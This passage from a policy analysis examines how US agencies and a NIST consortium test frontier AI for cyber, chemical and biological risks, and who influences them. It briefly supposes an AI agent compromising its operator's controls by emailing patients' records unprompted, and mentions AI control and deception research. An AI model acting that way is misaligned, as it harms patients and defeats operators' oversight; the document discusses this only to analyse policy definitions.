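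This secrecy makes the tests possible but leaves the public with little information about them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### The NSA's role in cyber testing

In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA a central role in testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

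NIST has a small part in this. The agencies must consult it while they design the process, but the order does not list it among the bodies that the NSA's director consults about whether a model qualifies. The consortium has no stated role. The White House finalised the voluntary framework for developers in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

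The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. It recommends independent assessment by federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. All four organisations belong to the consortium, as does the federation. But the paper proposes that the centres do this work under their existing arrangements with the Defense Department, not through the consortium.

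The June order's testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities. Tests for chemical and biological misuse remain with CAISSI, whose duties include leading unclassified evaluations of these risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The consortium also has its own group on these risks.

### The chemical and biological group

NIST has published very little about this group, which was probably part of the 2024 working group on evaluations or the one on safety and security. NIST appears to have first named it publicly when it announced the restart in May 2026.

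Its main documented work is the presentation at the December 2024 plenary on capability assessment, threat modelling and evaluation methodology. NIST described it as "identifying paths to advance the science" of evaluating misuse. This suggests that members had agreed on what needed research, not that they had a finished test.

The three areas depend on one another. A model that explains university chemistry clearly may be no help to a trained chemist but a lot of help to a beginner, so testers need a threat model before they can choose tasks for the capability assessment. They also need a sound method for interpreting the result. A model may score 90 per cent on a written exam, but a beginner given its answers might still fail in a laboratory.

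One way to check is to give a harmless practical task to two groups, one with the model and one with only ordinary sources such as a search engine. The difference in their results measures uplift. This method is closer to the real danger than an exam, but it takes longer, costs more and needs many participants for a reliable result. A group that recommends one method over the other is therefore also deciding how much testing will cost developers and the government.

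There is no public record of the group between the plenary and the restart. This gap is weak evidence that anyone wanted to drop the subject, because the whole consortium seems to have slowed or stopped. The government may also have continued this work without the members. According to Longterm Wiki, CAISI had its own chemical and biological team by April 2026, one of six technical teams, though a wiki is not strong evidence for an office's internal structure.

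NIST has not said who leads the restarted group or whether it will use the findings from 2024. Several current members could contribute, including RAND, the frontier developers and Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. But SecureBio, a specialist in the subject, is no longer listed.

### Does membership matter if the tests happen elsewhere?

The table shows where the work on three severe risks takes place and what consortium members are known to have done.

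| Risk | Main testers | Documented work by consortium members |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | NSA for classified tests, CAISSI for unclassified ones | None found |
| Chemical and biological misuse | CAISSI | Presentation on methods in 2024 |
| Agents that evade their operators' controls | Developers and outside evaluators | Comments on government guidance in 2026 |

This division of labour considerably weakens the concern that a business-heavy consortium will leave severe risks untested. Even if every task group spent the next year on documentation templates, CAISI could still test a new model for biological misuse under its agreement with the developer.

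CAISSI can also get new tests without the consortium. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and potentially harmful uses. Scale is a consortium member, but it developed the test with CAISSI under their separate agreement, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

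DualChem also shows that work outside the consortium can involve commercial interests. Scale sells services to AI developers, and a test made with the government is good publicity. Scale's policy head told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have never seen, because models can learn the answers to widely available ones. The argument is technically sound, but it also favours companies that write new tests.

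Developers may have more influence over these agreements than over the consortium, because they decide whether to sign, they can negotiate the terms, and CAISI depends on them for early access. The government has some leverage too, so a developer may not feel entirely free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

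CAISI is also poorly placed to resist pressure. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 it lost a new director within days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to part of the White House.

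CAISI has also become less open. In June, Trump administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Later that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research but was still issuing guidance. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has persuaded CAISI to soften a finding. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared this could happen but gave no example.

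Congress may establish the office in law, which would make it more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to do so.

### How the consortium could still affect testing

The consortium could reduce testing by taking up the time of the few government scientists who know how to do it. Some evidence suggests that the consortium and the government's testers share staff. In December 2024 NIST described the consortium's work as a "close partnership" with experts from AISI and the AI Innovation Lab, another part of NIST. CAISI and the consortium now also share a senior manager, because the head of NIST is acting director of CAISI.

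None of this shows that the consortium delayed a test. NIST has not published a separate budget for the consortium, or how many hours its staff spend on the consortium and on testing. Meetings with members may also save time, for example if a biologist at CAISI learns in an afternoon that three laboratories have already tried a method and found it unreliable.

The consortium could have a longer-lasting effect through definitions. Members of Task Group 8 commented on the October guidance on AI agents, which defines a "control incident". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the term means that an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, without being told to by the operator or an attacker.

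Suppose the hospital's assistant becomes an agent that can send letters by itself. If it emails patients' records to a stranger without being told to, that could be a control incident. If a hacker tricks it into sending the same records, that would not be one, although the patients would suffer the same harm. The distinction helps in studying why agents misbehave, and other rules may cover the hacker. But if Congress later used this definition to require companies to report control incidents, the wording would determine which cases the government heard about. It is unclear whether members' comments changed the definition.

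Such wording could take effect sooner through government purchasing than through a new law. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Companies that want federal customers would then have a reason to care about the tests, even though NIST cannot require them.

Industry's influence on tests for chemical and biological misuse depends more on who belongs to one task group than on the share of firms in the whole consortium. If only developers attended, they might settle on written exams, which are quick and unlikely to delay a release. Biologists and independent evaluators would be more likely to ask whether an exam predicts what people can do in a laboratory. CAISI could ignore a weak recommendation, but its small staff might adopt one to save time. Industry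 could plausibly influence testing this way, but there is no evidence that it has.

### What METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research have contributed

METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and all seven frontier developers are still members. No public document credits any of the ten with a specific contribution made through the consortium. Some have commented on NIST's drafts, but commenting was open to anyone.

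Any contributions from the three non-profits are most likely to be in Task Group 8. METR measures how well agents complete long tasks, Apollo tests models for deception, and Redwood studies how to use a model safely when its developer cannot fully trust it. All three subjects are close to the group's work on monitoring and containing agents. NIST credited the group's members collectively for their feedback on the October guidance, so some of these organisations may well have helped.

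The guidance also recommends that developers work with independent evaluators to check their controls. This would benefit organisations such as METR and Apollo, which do such work, but it is also reasonable advice because developers might overlook their own mistakes.

These members may have done work for which they aren't credited, since NIST's publicity rules discourage them from describing it. They could also help the government outside the consortium, because CAISI may sign agreements with evaluators as well as developers. According to NIST, CAISI has already signed a separate CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit.
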